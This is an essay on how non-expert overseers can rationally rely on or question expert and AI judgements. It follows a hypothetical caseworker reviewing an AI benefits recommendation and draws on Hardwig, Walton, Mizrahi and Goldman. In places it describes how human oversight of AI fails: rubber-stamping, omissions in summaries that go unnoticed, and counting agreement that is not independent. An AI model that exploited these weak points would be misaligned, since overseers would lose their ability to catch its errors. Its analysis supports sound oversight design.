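# Expert judgement, deference and the design of oversight roles for non-experts

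## Non-expert overseers and what they depend on

Human oversight of an AI system means giving a person, the overseer, the job of monitoring the system and intervening when its outputs or actions create a risk. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge its success by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Overseers often know less about the subject than the system, or the experts behind it, appear to know. A non-expert overseer could not reliably have produced the output and cannot fully assess it from their own knowledge of the field. Philosophers were asking what such a person can reasonably believe, and on whose word, long before there were AI systems to oversee.

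A hypothetical caseworker in a benefits office has no medical training. A former warehouse worker has claimed a benefit for people too ill to work, citing a back injury and depression. An AI system has processed about 200 pages of his medical records and produced a one-page recommendation to reject the claim. The page contains a quotation from a physiotherapist's letter, a points total on the office's scale of functional limits, a statement that the file shows no psychiatric treatment, and the conclusion that the man could do seated work. The caseworker must approve or reject the recommendation. If she gets it wrong, either a sick man loses his income or the state pays somebody who could work.

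Real offices come close to this. In December 2021 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a tool that gathers veterans' records and summarises the medical evidence before staff decide disability claims, according to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*.

### Knowing the subject, the system and the check

The caseworker's obvious gap is medicine, but an overseer needs three kinds of knowledge. She needs to know the subject (what a damaged disc does to somebody who sits all day), the AI system and its failures (that it garbles scanned handwriting, say), and the checking procedure, which covers what to look at, in what order, and what to do when things don't match. An orthopaedic surgeon in her job would know about discs but might have no idea about the handwriting problem, while an engineer who built the system would know about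 that problem but not understand the scan report.

Writers on oversight already allow for this split. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of a hospital where one person monitors the system's technical functions in aggregate while medical professionals evaluate individual outputs. On that account, an overseer may have training in detecting AI failures but no expertise in the task itself.

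People who know the subject can still struggle to oversee an AI system. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two student test exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. The participants knew the material and had a sample solution on paper. They often went through every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, they wanted a clear account of their task and some insight into the system's abilities and how it reached its grades. The findings come from what four groups said about their own work, so they are better evidence of how the job feels than of how many wrong grades overseers miss.

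Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee good oversight either. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviewed 24 publications, most of them on tests and questionnaires of AI competence, and argues for measuring three things separately: knowledge of AI, checking of its claims, and well-judged reliance on it. A person can know a lot about AI and still rely on it badly, while someone with little technical knowledge can check its claims carefully. People are also poor judges of their own AI literacy. Verí pooled three studies in which participants both rated their AI literacy and took a test of it, and found a correlation of 0.055 between the two, with a confidence interval that includes zero. All three studies come from one research programme, so the figure may change. Still, asking people how good they are with AI gives an office little basis for choosing overseers.

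The checking procedure is probably the easiest of these things to teach. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which sets out a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, holds that oversight gains its safety value from a defined procedure. The steps include establishing the answer independently, recomputing quantities from the inputs, and tracing any divergence to quoted evidence. Argumentation theorists have a similar procedure, a standard set of questions to put to any appeal to expert opinion. A procedure lets a non-expert check more, but it does not replace all the expertise she lacks. The caseworker could soon learn to recompute a total and trace a quotation, but she could not establish independently whether the man's back allows seated work.

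How much domain knowledge matters depends on the task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that people who knew about lending had better calibrated trust in an AI aid for peer-to-peer loans, and that users without enough knowledge to judge an output tended to follow the AI's explanations indiscriminately. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Sun and collaborators in which novices and domain experts worked on improving a chatbot. The novices could match the experts on some of the lower-level sorting, but the experts contributed more where the work took judgement, such as creating a new category of request.

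### Why nobody can check everything

Even a conscientious caseworker has to take some things on trust, and Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explains why everyone does. He starts from things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it, much of it makes sense only after long training, and life is short. Epistemic dependence is the condition of holding beliefs that rest on evidence only other people have.

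Hardwig uses two people to explain how such beliefs can still be rational. A has done the inquiry and has good reasons to believe some claim. B has not, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig thinks this makes B's belief in the claim rational, even if B is not competent to do the inquiry, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence and perhaps does not understand it. His main argument is that if B's belief is irrational, so is a very large share of what people in any complex culture believe, and they become less rational as their culture learns more. He considers that absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

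Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group spent about 60 more analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could make the theoretical revisions their result might require.

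Hardwig adds that a chain of trust has to end with someone who holds the evidence. The caseworker can check this without medical knowledge by tracing the recommendation back to the physiotherapist's letter, and the letter back to an examination of the man. If the conclusion about seated work doesn't trace back to anyone who examined him, something is wrong, regardless of his medical condition.

Hardwig also holds that B's reasons for trusting A add nothing to the case for the claim. He grants that whether grounds for trusting an expert count as evidence depends on what "evidence" means, but he insists that B's reasons depend on A's. If the caseworker approves because the system is usually right, a manager who treats her signature as a second opinion has counted a single judgement twice.

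Hardwig goes further. He thinks a layperson who recognises someone as an expert may raise objections but must let the expert settle them, unless there is reason to suspect bias or bad faith. Other philosophers dispute that. The caseworker example requires only the weaker claim that she will have to take a great deal on trust whatever she does. Hardwig's A is also a person who has carried out a sustained inquiry, so putting an AI system in A's place requires further argument.

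### When checking is easier than producing

Dependence would leave an overseer with almost nothing to do if checking an answer always took the skill needed to produce it. Often it takes far less. To produce an answer, one has to search through possibilities; to check an answer, one takes a single candidate and tests it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a machine-learning paper, puts the gap down to the cost of that search. Anyone who can check answers can in principle produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each, though it may take forever. (Whether there is always a way round the search is the P versus NP question, a famous open problem in computer science.)

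Finding the one sentence in 200 pages that bears on a man's ability to sit takes a long read and some medical understanding. Checking that the quoted sentence is on page 87, in a letter about this man, takes a minute, and adding up the points takes about as long.

Language models show the same gap on much harder material. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to mathematics problems step by step. On all but a few problems, each model judged steps correctly more often than it had written correct ones.

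Having the right reference material can matter more to a checker than knowledge. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had language models mark answers to mathematics questions. They measured agreement with the true marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A small model that was given the correct answer scored 0.97, while a model nearly 400 times its size scored 0.72 without it. This evidence comes from machines marking mathematics, and a caseworker has no answer sheet for the condition of a man's back. But the caseworker can check the quotation against the original letter and the points against the office's scale.

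Other tasks offer no such shortcut. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that checking can take almost as much effort as solving, or even more. For example, a program may be fairly easy to write, but showing that it has no security holes can require a full audit. A diagnosis is also hard to check. A reader can't tell from the words "could do seated work" whether they are right. To test them, a doctor would have to go back over the examination, the scans and the other possible explanations, which is most of the work of reaching the conclusion. Anyone can look up the citations in a long legal opinion, but it takes a lawyer to tell whether the argument holds and whether it leaves out a case that goes the other way.

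*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on doing research with AI agents, claims that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer first has to reconstruct the author's logic. That can't be true of every script, but it is easy to believe the paper's prediction that reviewers under deadline pressure will skim the code and approve output that looks plausible.

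The line about psychiatric treatment may be the one most likely to mislead the caseworker. It looks like a plain fact, and checking it takes hardly any medical knowledge. But it reports an absence, so she has to read all 200 pages to confirm it, whereas she could confirm a quotation by opening one page. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes, for language models, between judging an item that is in front of you and listing what ought to be there, and notes that an omission gives no signal of its own.

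Somebody who sees only a summary has no way to notice what is missing from it, and automated systems do leave things out. According to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, the VA's inspector general reported 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and had incomplete evidence summaries. KSL reports that the department's count of errors in collecting evidence for claims rose from over 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026, while it was expanding its summarising tool. The department denies that the tool causes errors, and the rise in errors during the expansion does not prove that it does.

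### Reliance, deference and two kinds of authority

Reliance means giving weight to a source's judgement because there are grounds to think it reliable on this question, while staying ready to withdraw that weight. The caseworker relies on the system's dates if she knows that it has seldom got dates wrong and would stop if she found a letter dated next year. Deference goes further and means letting the source's judgement replace one's own. The caseworker defers if she accepts that the man can do seated work because the system concluded so, and forms no view herself. Deference can be justified, as Hardwig argues. It is uncritical when no sign of error would interrupt it, as when a caseworker would approve even after finding that the quoted letter concerns another patient.

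"Authority" has two senses here that are easily confused. Epistemic authority is standing to be believed on a subject because of superior knowledge or reliability. A consultant who examined the man has epistemic authority about his spine. Administrative authority is standing to decide or command because of an office or role. The caseworker, not the consultant, has administrative authority over the claim. British practice separates the two in the same way. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) explains that a health professional assesses the claimant and the department's decision maker takes the final decision.

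People can have the power to decide and barely use it. *An Independent Review of the Work Capability Assessment* (Harrington, 2010) examined how British incapacity claims were decided. Health professionals at a contractor, Atos, assessed the claimants, and staff at the government's job centres made the decisions. Officially the assessment was only advice, but the staff departed from it in only about two per cent of cases. One of them told the review, "I don't know enough about it to overrule what they're saying." The assessors, meanwhile, believed they were only advising. Harrington called the result a "decision gap", which could leave nobody claiming responsibility for the decision.

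The appeals suggest that the advice was not right often enough to justify such close agreement. The office found about 209,200 people fit for work on claims that began between October 2008 and August 2009. By the end of June 2010, tribunals had found in favour of 27,500 of them, or 13 per cent, and other appeals were still waiting to be heard. The staff had overruled Atos for only 2.3 per cent of the people it advised were fit for work. Part of this difference arose because tribunals could consider evidence that the staff never saw. But caseworkers could probably have caught some of these cases, since Harrington also found that staff often failed to properly consider the additional evidence that claimants sent in.

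The pattern changed over time. In the fourth-year review of the same assessment, Litchfield noted steady growth in the number of people whom decision makers moved into the middle category, for those who might work later with the right support. People in a non-medical role were evidently able to depart from expert advice, though more departures did not necessarily mean better decisions.

The caseworker's check is more than a formality only if a wrong recommendation would at least sometimes lead her to replace it with her own decision or refer the case to someone with the expertise to decide. Whether she does so depends on what she knows, what she sees, and what the office allows her to do.

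## When an appeal to expert opinion is sound and when it is a fallacy

Most argumentation theorists now think that some appeals to experts are reasonable and others are fallacies, meaning bad arguments that people easily mistake for good ones. Telling the two apart is harder than listing the appeal to authority as a fallacy, as logic textbooks did for a long time. If the textbooks were right, the caseworker would reason badly every time she took a doctor's word for something, and so would everyone else Hardwig describes.

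Accounts of this fallacy usually start with a passage in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which Walton and Koszowy discuss in *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy* (2014). Locke says people think it a "breach of modesty" to question someone who has made a name through learning, eminence or power. A debater can exploit this by quoting such a person and treating anyone who still disagrees as insolent. The Latin name for the move, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, means roughly "argument from modesty".

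The person quoted may be right, but a listener who gives way out of embarrassment would also give way if that person were wrong. Mistakes often come to light only because somebody objects, so a listener who thinks it rude to object will accept mistakes along with truths.

The official who told Harrington's review about not knowing enough to overrule the assessors gave ignorance, rather than politeness, as the reason. Someone who doesn't know medicine can have good reason to accept a medical judgement, but should still ask what it is based on.

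### The scheme and its six questions

Douglas Walton's solution was to write down the form of a reasonable appeal to an expert, together with the questions that it ought to survive. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives several versions, which come to this:

1. E is an expert in subject domain S.
2. E asserts that A is true.
3. A falls within S.
4. Therefore, A is plausibly true.

Suppose that E is the physiotherapist whose letter is in the warehouse worker's file, and A is the claim that he can sit for half an hour at most. Premise 1 requires her to be an expert, unlike a neighbour who merely has opinions about backs. Premise 2 requires A to be based on something she actually wrote. Premise 3 requires A to fall within her field, because her training would be no help if A were about the man's pension.

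The conclusion is only "plausibly" true because the argument is defeasible. It gives a reason to accept A for now, but new information can remove that reason even if all three premises are still true. Walton explains this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. If an object looks red, an observer has a reason to think it is red. If the observer then learns that a red light is shining on it, the object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so. Pollock called this kind of discovery an undercutter, because it breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. A rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion is false. The caseworker would have an undercutter for the letter if she learned that the physiotherapist had another patient's notes open, and a rebutter if she learned that the man drove a taxi for eight hours last Tuesday.

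The scheme has six critical questions. The expertise question is how credible E is as an expert. An appeal to what "experts say" fails this question because nobody can check the credentials of unnamed people, and Walton counts this among the most common faults in everyday appeals. The field question is whether E's expertise covers A. An orthopaedic surgeon's remark that the man's depression is mild fails this question.

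The opinion question is what the expert, E, said that implies the claim, A. If the physiotherapist wrote that the man can sit for half an hour, and the AI system's page cites her letter to support a full day of seated work, the appeal fails even though she is a real expert and was right. The trustworthiness question is whether E is personally reliable, which means unbiased, honest and careful. An assessor who pastes the same paragraph about mobility into every report is not personally reliable.

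The consistency question is whether an expert's claim agrees with what other experts assert, and the backup evidence question is whether the claim rests on evidence. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, gives a real example of a claim that fails on consistency and one that fails on backup evidence. In the first, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other experts who tried to repeat the result could not. In the second, the FBI estimated that counterfeiting cost American businesses $200–250 billion a year, but it had no record of the data or method behind the figure.

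It matters who has the burden of proof once somebody has asked a question. In earlier versions of the scheme, any of the six questions suspended the argument until somebody answered it, so a stubborn questioner could hold up any argument forever. Walton and his collaborators later built Carneades, a computer model of argument that assigns the burden according to the question. Merely asking for the expert's evidence obliges whoever is relying on the expert to provide it, and the appeal fails if they don't. But a challenge to the expert's trustworthiness, or a claim that other experts disagree, has no effect until the challenger supports it.

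This makes the situation Locke described much less awkward. The caseworker can ask what the conclusion about seated work is based on without having medical knowledge or suspecting anyone. She does need some evidence before she calls the assessor careless.

Walton gives laypeople more to do than Hardwig does, but his rule that an appeal stands once somebody has answered the questions "adequately" is difficult for them to apply. The caseworker can find out whether anyone examined the man, but not whether the examination supports the conclusion. Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, argues that she needs only a justified belief that the expert worked professionally from evidence, which she can have without being able to assess the evidence herself. This seems right, but it means that the six questions will expose experts who are careless, misquoted or out of their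 field much more often than competent experts who are simply mistaken.

### The Getty kouros

Walton applied the scheme to a real dispute. In 1985 the Getty Museum in California paid seven million dollars for a kouros, a type of ancient Greek statue that shows a standing naked youth. Experts came to doubt its authenticity, and the museum's label read "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery" when Walton wrote about the case in 2014.

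Two geologists had provided evidence that the statue was authentic. Norman Herz determined, with 90 per cent probability, that the marble came from the Greek island of Thasos. Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of the statue's surface. He concluded that this could only have happened over many centuries, so a forger could not have made it.

But no archaeological record traced the statue to Greece, and a letter about its history, dated 1952, had a postcode that did not exist until 1972. In the 1990s, the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same loss of magnesium in a laboratory. According to Walton, Margolis's own findings confirmed hers.

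Kastner showed that a forger could have aged the stone. This did not prove that the statue was a forgery, but it removed the reason Margolis had given for ruling forgery out. His training and honesty were never in question. A museum curator who knew no chemistry could reasonably have taken his word that the surface was centuries old, but only until her experiment.

Herz's finding about where the stone came from holds up, but under the opinion question it proves little, because a modern forger could also have used marble from Thasos. Walton fairly counts the finding as support for the statue's authenticity, but it doesn't establish when the statue was carved.

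The postcode is the detail most relevant to a non-expert overseer. Spotting it took no knowledge of Greek art or geochemistry, yet it weakened the case for authenticity as much as anything the scientists found. Walton thinks the provenance was so weak that, even before Kastner's result, the statue could not meet the art world's standard of proof, which is high because forgers are so skilled. The two geologists' evidence might have met a standard of "more likely than not".

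He also admits that his model cannot calculate how much stronger or weaker an argument becomes when another supports or attacks it. The questions show what a dispute among experts depends on, but not how to choose between the experts.

### Taking advice for an order

Locke listed both learning and power as sources of authority. Learning gives a person epistemic authority, while power gives administrative authority, and Walton and Koszowy think that confusing the two may explain how the fallacy works.

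An appeal to administrative authority follows a separate scheme from an appeal to expert opinion. Somebody who holds authority in an institution tells me to do something, so I should do it. The basic critical questions are whether I come under that institution, whether the instruction applies to my circumstances, whether I have understood it correctly, and whether the person really holds the position. None of these questions is about evidence. An instruction can bind people even when the person who gives it knows less about the matter than they do.

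One person can hold both kinds of authority. In Walton and Koszowy's example, a doctor advises a patient on which medication would suit her, and may also revoke an elderly patient's driving licence on medical grounds. The first patient can reasonably ask for evidence before believing the advice. The elderly patient loses the licence even if unconvinced by the evidence, but may be able to challenge the ruling.

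People tend to feel that orders are less open to question than opinions. A patient who hears her doctor's opinion as a ruling will therefore feel that she shouldn't question it, and will give it obedience it doesn't warrant. A boss can make the reverse mistake by expecting staff to accept his factual claims because he is entitled to give them orders. If a manager tells a caseworker to follow an AI system's recommendations unless she finds an error, the instruction may be legitimate, but it gives her no evidence that a particular recommendation is right.

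The British job centres look like an example, since officials there hardly ever departed from the assessors' advice. But Harrington's figures can't show whether the officials mistook the advice for a ruling or just felt unqualified to disagree. Walton and Koszowy present the slide only as a hypothesis, and they end by suggesting that simple undue deference might explain fallacious appeals of both kinds.

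### Are experts reliable enough?

Mizrahi argues that an appeal to expert opinion is weak unless an expert's saying something makes it significantly more likely to be true, and that research on expertise shows it doesn't. He is criticising the inference from "expert E says that p" to "p" when nobody yet knows whether p is true and the expert's word is the only reason to believe it. His criticism does not cover appeals to what most experts agree on.

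Mizrahi's best evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, who followed the predictions of academics, economists, policymakers and journalists over a long period and found them only slightly more accurate than chance. Mizrahi also cites studies in which clinical psychologists got no better results from therapy than non-experts, and figures suggesting that about two-thirds of the findings in top medical journals are rejected within a few years. Tax returns prepared by professionals were more likely to contain errors than those prepared by non-professionals. At Cook County Hospital in Chicago, emergency staff correctly diagnosed 75 per cent of the chest-pain patients who were having a heart attack when they relied on their own judgement, and 95 per cent when they followed a step-by-step decision procedure. Mizrahi argues that we have no more reason to trust experts than to trust a watch that is right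 55 per cent of the time.

Mizrahi later challenged another possible defence of experts, that they are less biased than the rest of us. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* collects studies in which doctors responded differently to the same treatment depending on whether the researchers described it as a gain or a loss. It also includes studies in which professional philosophers' moral judgements about hypothetical cases changed with the order of the cases.

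This is a useful warning against treating an expert's title as proof, but most of the evidence doesn't show that experts are close to guessing. Mizrahi cites a 1 in 12 chance that a doctor's diagnosis is wrong in a way that could seriously harm the patient. That is alarming, but most diagnoses could still be right. The hospital study shows that doctors do better with a good procedure, which someone with medical expertise presumably had to design.

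The studies of therapists and tax preparers compare experts with non-experts, but Botting points out that an expert who does no better than a novice may still do better than chance. If both usually get the answer right, both are worth listening to. Mizrahi, in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, replies that novices know nothing of the subject, so they have to guess and will be right half the time. This reply holds only for yes-or-no questions and for novices who know nothing. People who fill in their own tax returns know a good deal about their own income, and the "novices" in one of the medical studies he relies on were hospital interns.

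Walton objects that the bare inference from "an expert said so" to "it's true" leaves out everything that makes an appeal to an expert reasonable. The scheme is supposed to prevent people from making that inference without asking any of the critical questions. Mizrahi had anticipated this objection with a dilemma. If the expert's claim doesn't rest on evidence, nobody should believe it on the expert's word. If it does, the evidence is part of the reason for believing it, so the expert's word is not the only reason. He makes the same argument about agreement with other experts.

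The dilemma is sound as far as it goes, but Botting notices that if an expert's opinion plus grounds for thinking it reliable can make a strong argument, then the objection is mainly to calling it an "argument from expert opinion". That label doesn't matter to a caseworker. The two sides also mean different things by "fallacious". Mizrahi calls an argument fallacious when its premises give little support to its conclusion, whereas Walton reserves the term for appeals that block the critical questions.

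Botting's main objection is that a person who relies on an expert shouldn't end up more confident than the expert was, a principle he calls doubt-preservation. If an economist offers a best guess, the listener has a best guess, and it isn't a problem that best guesses often turn out wrong. He would even take an even-odds bet based on a watch that is right 55 per cent of the time. He thinks most of the experts in the studies were speaking tentatively. That is believable for forecasters, but he includes Fleischmann and Pons, who had publicly announced a discovery.

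Mizrahi answers that how firmly an expert believes something is separate from how well the evidence supports it. He is right, and his paper on bias cites studies that found overconfidence in doctors, lawyers and engineers. Doubt-preservation therefore works as an upper limit on the listener's confidence. The listener has reason to hesitate when the expert does, but needs more than the expert's confidence to be confident.

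Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, points out that the evidence against relying on expert opinion comes from Tetlock and others who are themselves experts on expertise. If expert opinion is worthless, so is theirs. According to Botting, Mizrahi replies that he trusts these researchers only to have followed proper procedures, not to have good judgement. But that is already a good deal of trust, and a patient could trust a radiologist in the same way.

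Seidel also argues that nobody can assess the reliability of "experts" in general, because it differs from one domain to another. These differences are probably due in large part to feedback. An anaesthetist who misjudges a dose sees the patient's blood pressure drop within minutes. Someone who forecasts whether a government will survive may wait ten years for the answer, and by then the situation has changed too much for the lesson to be useful. Therapists seldom find out how a patient would have done without them. The worst results in Mizrahi's list come from political forecasting, which fits this explanation, but the list can't confirm it because it does not sort experts by the feedback they get.

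The point also counts against some of the experts the caseworker depends on. An assessor who finds people fit for work may never learn whether they kept a job.

Mizrahi has not shown that appeals to experts are weak in general, but his first premise still stands. The premise is that an expert's word is no reason to believe a claim if it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. His critics don't really contest this, and Seidel explicitly says he has no objection to it. Whether an expert's word does make a claim more likely to be true has to be checked field by field.

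### A test for appeals to experts

An appeal to an expert is sound when the person making it has grounds to think the expert is usually right about this kind of question, and no unanswered reason to think this case is an exception. They should be no more confident than the expert, and ready to drop the conclusion if such a reason turns up. A title supports the appeal only if people who hold it tend to be reliable on that kind of question. The appeal is a fallacy when prestige, rank or the fear of seeming rude replaces grounds for trusting the expert, or stops anyone from asking about them.

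Suppose the caseworker believes the physiotherapist because her letter is on impressive hospital notepaper. The physiotherapist is competent, and what she wrote is true. The appeal is still unsound, because the caseworker would have believed a wrong letter on the same notepaper. Someone else could make a sound appeal to the same letter after checking that the physiotherapist examined the man and that assessments like hers usually prove correct.

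Botting imagines the reverse, a habitual liar who, despite his intentions, almost always says true things. Botting thinks a listener who knows this record can rely on the liar as she would on a barometer. The test supports this because it concerns reliability, not good character, which is one reason it might extend to AI systems. But unlike a barometer, the liar could change his mind about deceiving people, so his past record is a less reliable guide to what he will say next.

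A sound appeal can also lead to a false conclusion. Before Kastner's experiment, a curator had good grounds for believing Margolis's claim that no forger could have produced the statue's surface, because Margolis was a geologist writing about the chemistry of stone and he had evidence. The claim was false, but believing it was not bad reasoning. Mizrahi himself accepts that a strong argument can have a false conclusion. A curator who still believed Margolis after the experiment would have reasoned badly, as would one who let Margolis's opinion about the surface settle whether the statue was genuine and ignored the postcode.

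An appeal to an expert who is speaking outside their field is sometimes easy to judge. Seidel's example is a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who knows nothing about football and thinks that Bayern Munich will win the Champions League. The prize is no reason to agree. Ten years of accurate football predictions by the same physicist would be a reason, but the prize would still add nothing.

An appeal to expert opinion is harder to judge when the claim belongs to a field neighbouring the expert's own. Fleischmann and Pons were experts in electrochemistry, and they ran their experiment with electrochemical equipment, but their claim was about nuclear fusion, which belongs to physics. A layperson in 1989 could easily have thought it was all one subject. The safest course would have been to believe them about the electrochemistry and wait for nuclear physicists to assess the fusion claim before believing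 it.

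## How a layperson can judge between experts

Waiting for the physicists was good advice in 1989 because hardly anyone outside the laboratories had to make an immediate decision about cold fusion, but the caseworker does have to decide. Suppose the warehouse worker's file also contains a report by a doctor who examined him for the benefits office and concluded that he could sit through a full working day, while the physiotherapist thought half an hour was his limit. Both have relevant training and both saw him, so unless his back changed a great deal between the two appointments, at least one of them is wrong.

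Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls a layperson's choice between two experts the novice/two-expert problem. His novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them to choose between the experts. She therefore can't judge the experts the way scientists judge a colleague, by comparing the colleague's claims with what they already believe. She also has no time to become an expert herself. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reason to believe one expert more than the other.

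Goldman reads Hardwig as saying that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. He thinks this overlooks that the caseworker, who has neither the doctor's reasons nor the physiotherapist's, could have her own reasons for thinking that one of them has better reasons than the other. Goldman suggests five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give against each other, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

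All five methods assess the experts rather than the man's back. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that Goldman and his successors chose this approach because experts have much more training, so a novice who tries to settle the issue herself is unlikely to do it well. But a novice can't see expertise directly either. Goldman defines it as a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions with them. A novice mostly sees reputation, which people can have without expertise.

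### Judging an argument by how each side answers

Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't check from her own knowledge, and exoteric ones, which she may be able to check. For the caseworker, "the scan shows pressure on a nerve root" is esoteric, even if somebody explains the words to her, while "the appointment lasted twelve minutes" is exoteric. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and it usually takes expertise to tell whether they support the conclusion. So the novice can seldom get what Goldman calls direct justification, which comes from having good reason to accept the premises and to think they support the conclusion.

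Indirect justification comes from watching how the argument goes. Suppose the physiotherapist has an objection to every piece of evidence the doctor offers, and the doctor never has one to hers. The caseworker can't tell whether the objections are any good, but she can see who answers and who doesn't. A likely explanation is that the physiotherapist knows more about the question, which makes her more likely to be right. Goldman regards this as a real but inconclusive reason to believe her.

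Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives an example in which one side completely fails to answer the other. Somebody who rejects evolution claims that there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist responds with a series of whale ancestors, beginning with a four-legged animal, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The first speaker just repeats the claim. Anderson calls this dialogic irrationality, and a listener who couldn't tell one fossil from another can still see that the palaeontologist's evidence has gone unanswered.

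Anderson then supposes that the denier had replied that two of the animals were reptiles and so couldn't be ancestors of whales. This is false, but it has the form of a rational reply, and she accepts that a layperson couldn't accuse the speaker of dialogic irrationality. So a layperson can use this method to catch people who don't answer, but not people who give a confident but false reply. This limit is serious because anyone who knows how the audience is judging can make sure always to give some answer.

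Goldman mentions quick, smooth replies as another sign of mastery, but he puts little trust in them because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply the same way. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for a convincing one, as they do in adversarial courts.

The method also requires an exchange to watch, and a claimant's file may consist of documents whose authors never read each other. The caseworker can start an exchange by sending the physiotherapist's finding to the doctor and asking why he disagrees. He might answer that the man sat through a 50-minute interview without shifting in his chair, which she can understand and perhaps confirm. If he sends back the paragraph he had already written, that counts against him. (Researchers have tried a related idea with AI systems that argue in front of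 a judge.)

### Why agreement counts only when it is independent

If three more doctors agree with the first, their agreement gives a layperson no extra reason to believe the first doctor when they are only repeating that doctor's opinion. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However reliable the guru is, a thousand followers add nothing to his word. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four are passing on the same story.

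Suppose the caseworker starts with even odds on whether the man can sit all day, and each of her sources is right 80 per cent of the time about questions like this. A source will say he can 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. That answer is therefore four times as likely if he can as if he can't, so hearing it from one source moves the odds from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If a second source independently gives the same answer, the caseworker multiplies by four again and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if the second source copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because the two would have agreed whether the claim was true or false.

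Two sources are independent if, given what the truth is, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Independent sources may still agree nearly all the time, as two good thermometers do because both respond to the temperature.

Agreement can add something even without full independence. Goldman's condition is that the second expert, Y, must be more likely to agree with the first, X, when X is right than when X is wrong. For a claim H:

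P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Suppose a second doctor reads the first one's report, always endorses it when it is right, and notices the mistake half the time when it is wrong. His endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the odds that the claim is true from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89 per cent. A colleague who endorses only 40 per cent of the first doctor's reports is not a slavish follower, but his agreement adds nothing if he is just as likely to endorse a wrong report as a right one.

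The caseworker should therefore ask how each expert reached their opinion. A family doctor gives her new evidence by testing the man's back separately, or by reading the first report critically and looking for problems its author hadn't considered. A letter that merely repeats the report's conclusion adds no new evidence.

Counting experts can easily favour the wrong side. If each independent source is right 80 per cent of the time, ten experts who all repeat one report multiply the odds that their view is right by 4, while two who worked separately multiply them by 16. If the two disagree with the ten, and the odds were even beforehand, the odds are 4 to 1 that the two are right. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, partly because he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders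 than the scientists do.

Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between experts may assume there is none, and go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field commonly take their views from a third person or group.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general. The arithmetic showing that a perfect copy adds no evidence seems right as long as the caseworker already knows how reliable the original is. But often she doesn't, and if several sensible people who know the field have chosen to follow one specialist, their choice is some evidence that the specialist is good. The tenth such follower probably adds much less evidence than the first.

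### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as a further sign of agreement among experts, not as a separate kind of evidence. He assumes that examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A degree's value as evidence therefore depends on whether the people already in the field know their subject. A novice can easily check that a doctor has a medical degree, but would find it much harder to check the whole profession. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which have plenty of credentials but, according to Dawes, doubtful expertise.

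A layperson can often find out who pays an expert more easily than whether the expert is any good. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation, such as companies paying mainly for studies of drugs they expected to do well. Still, a reader who knew nothing about cancer could have used the sponsor's name to predict the conclusion.

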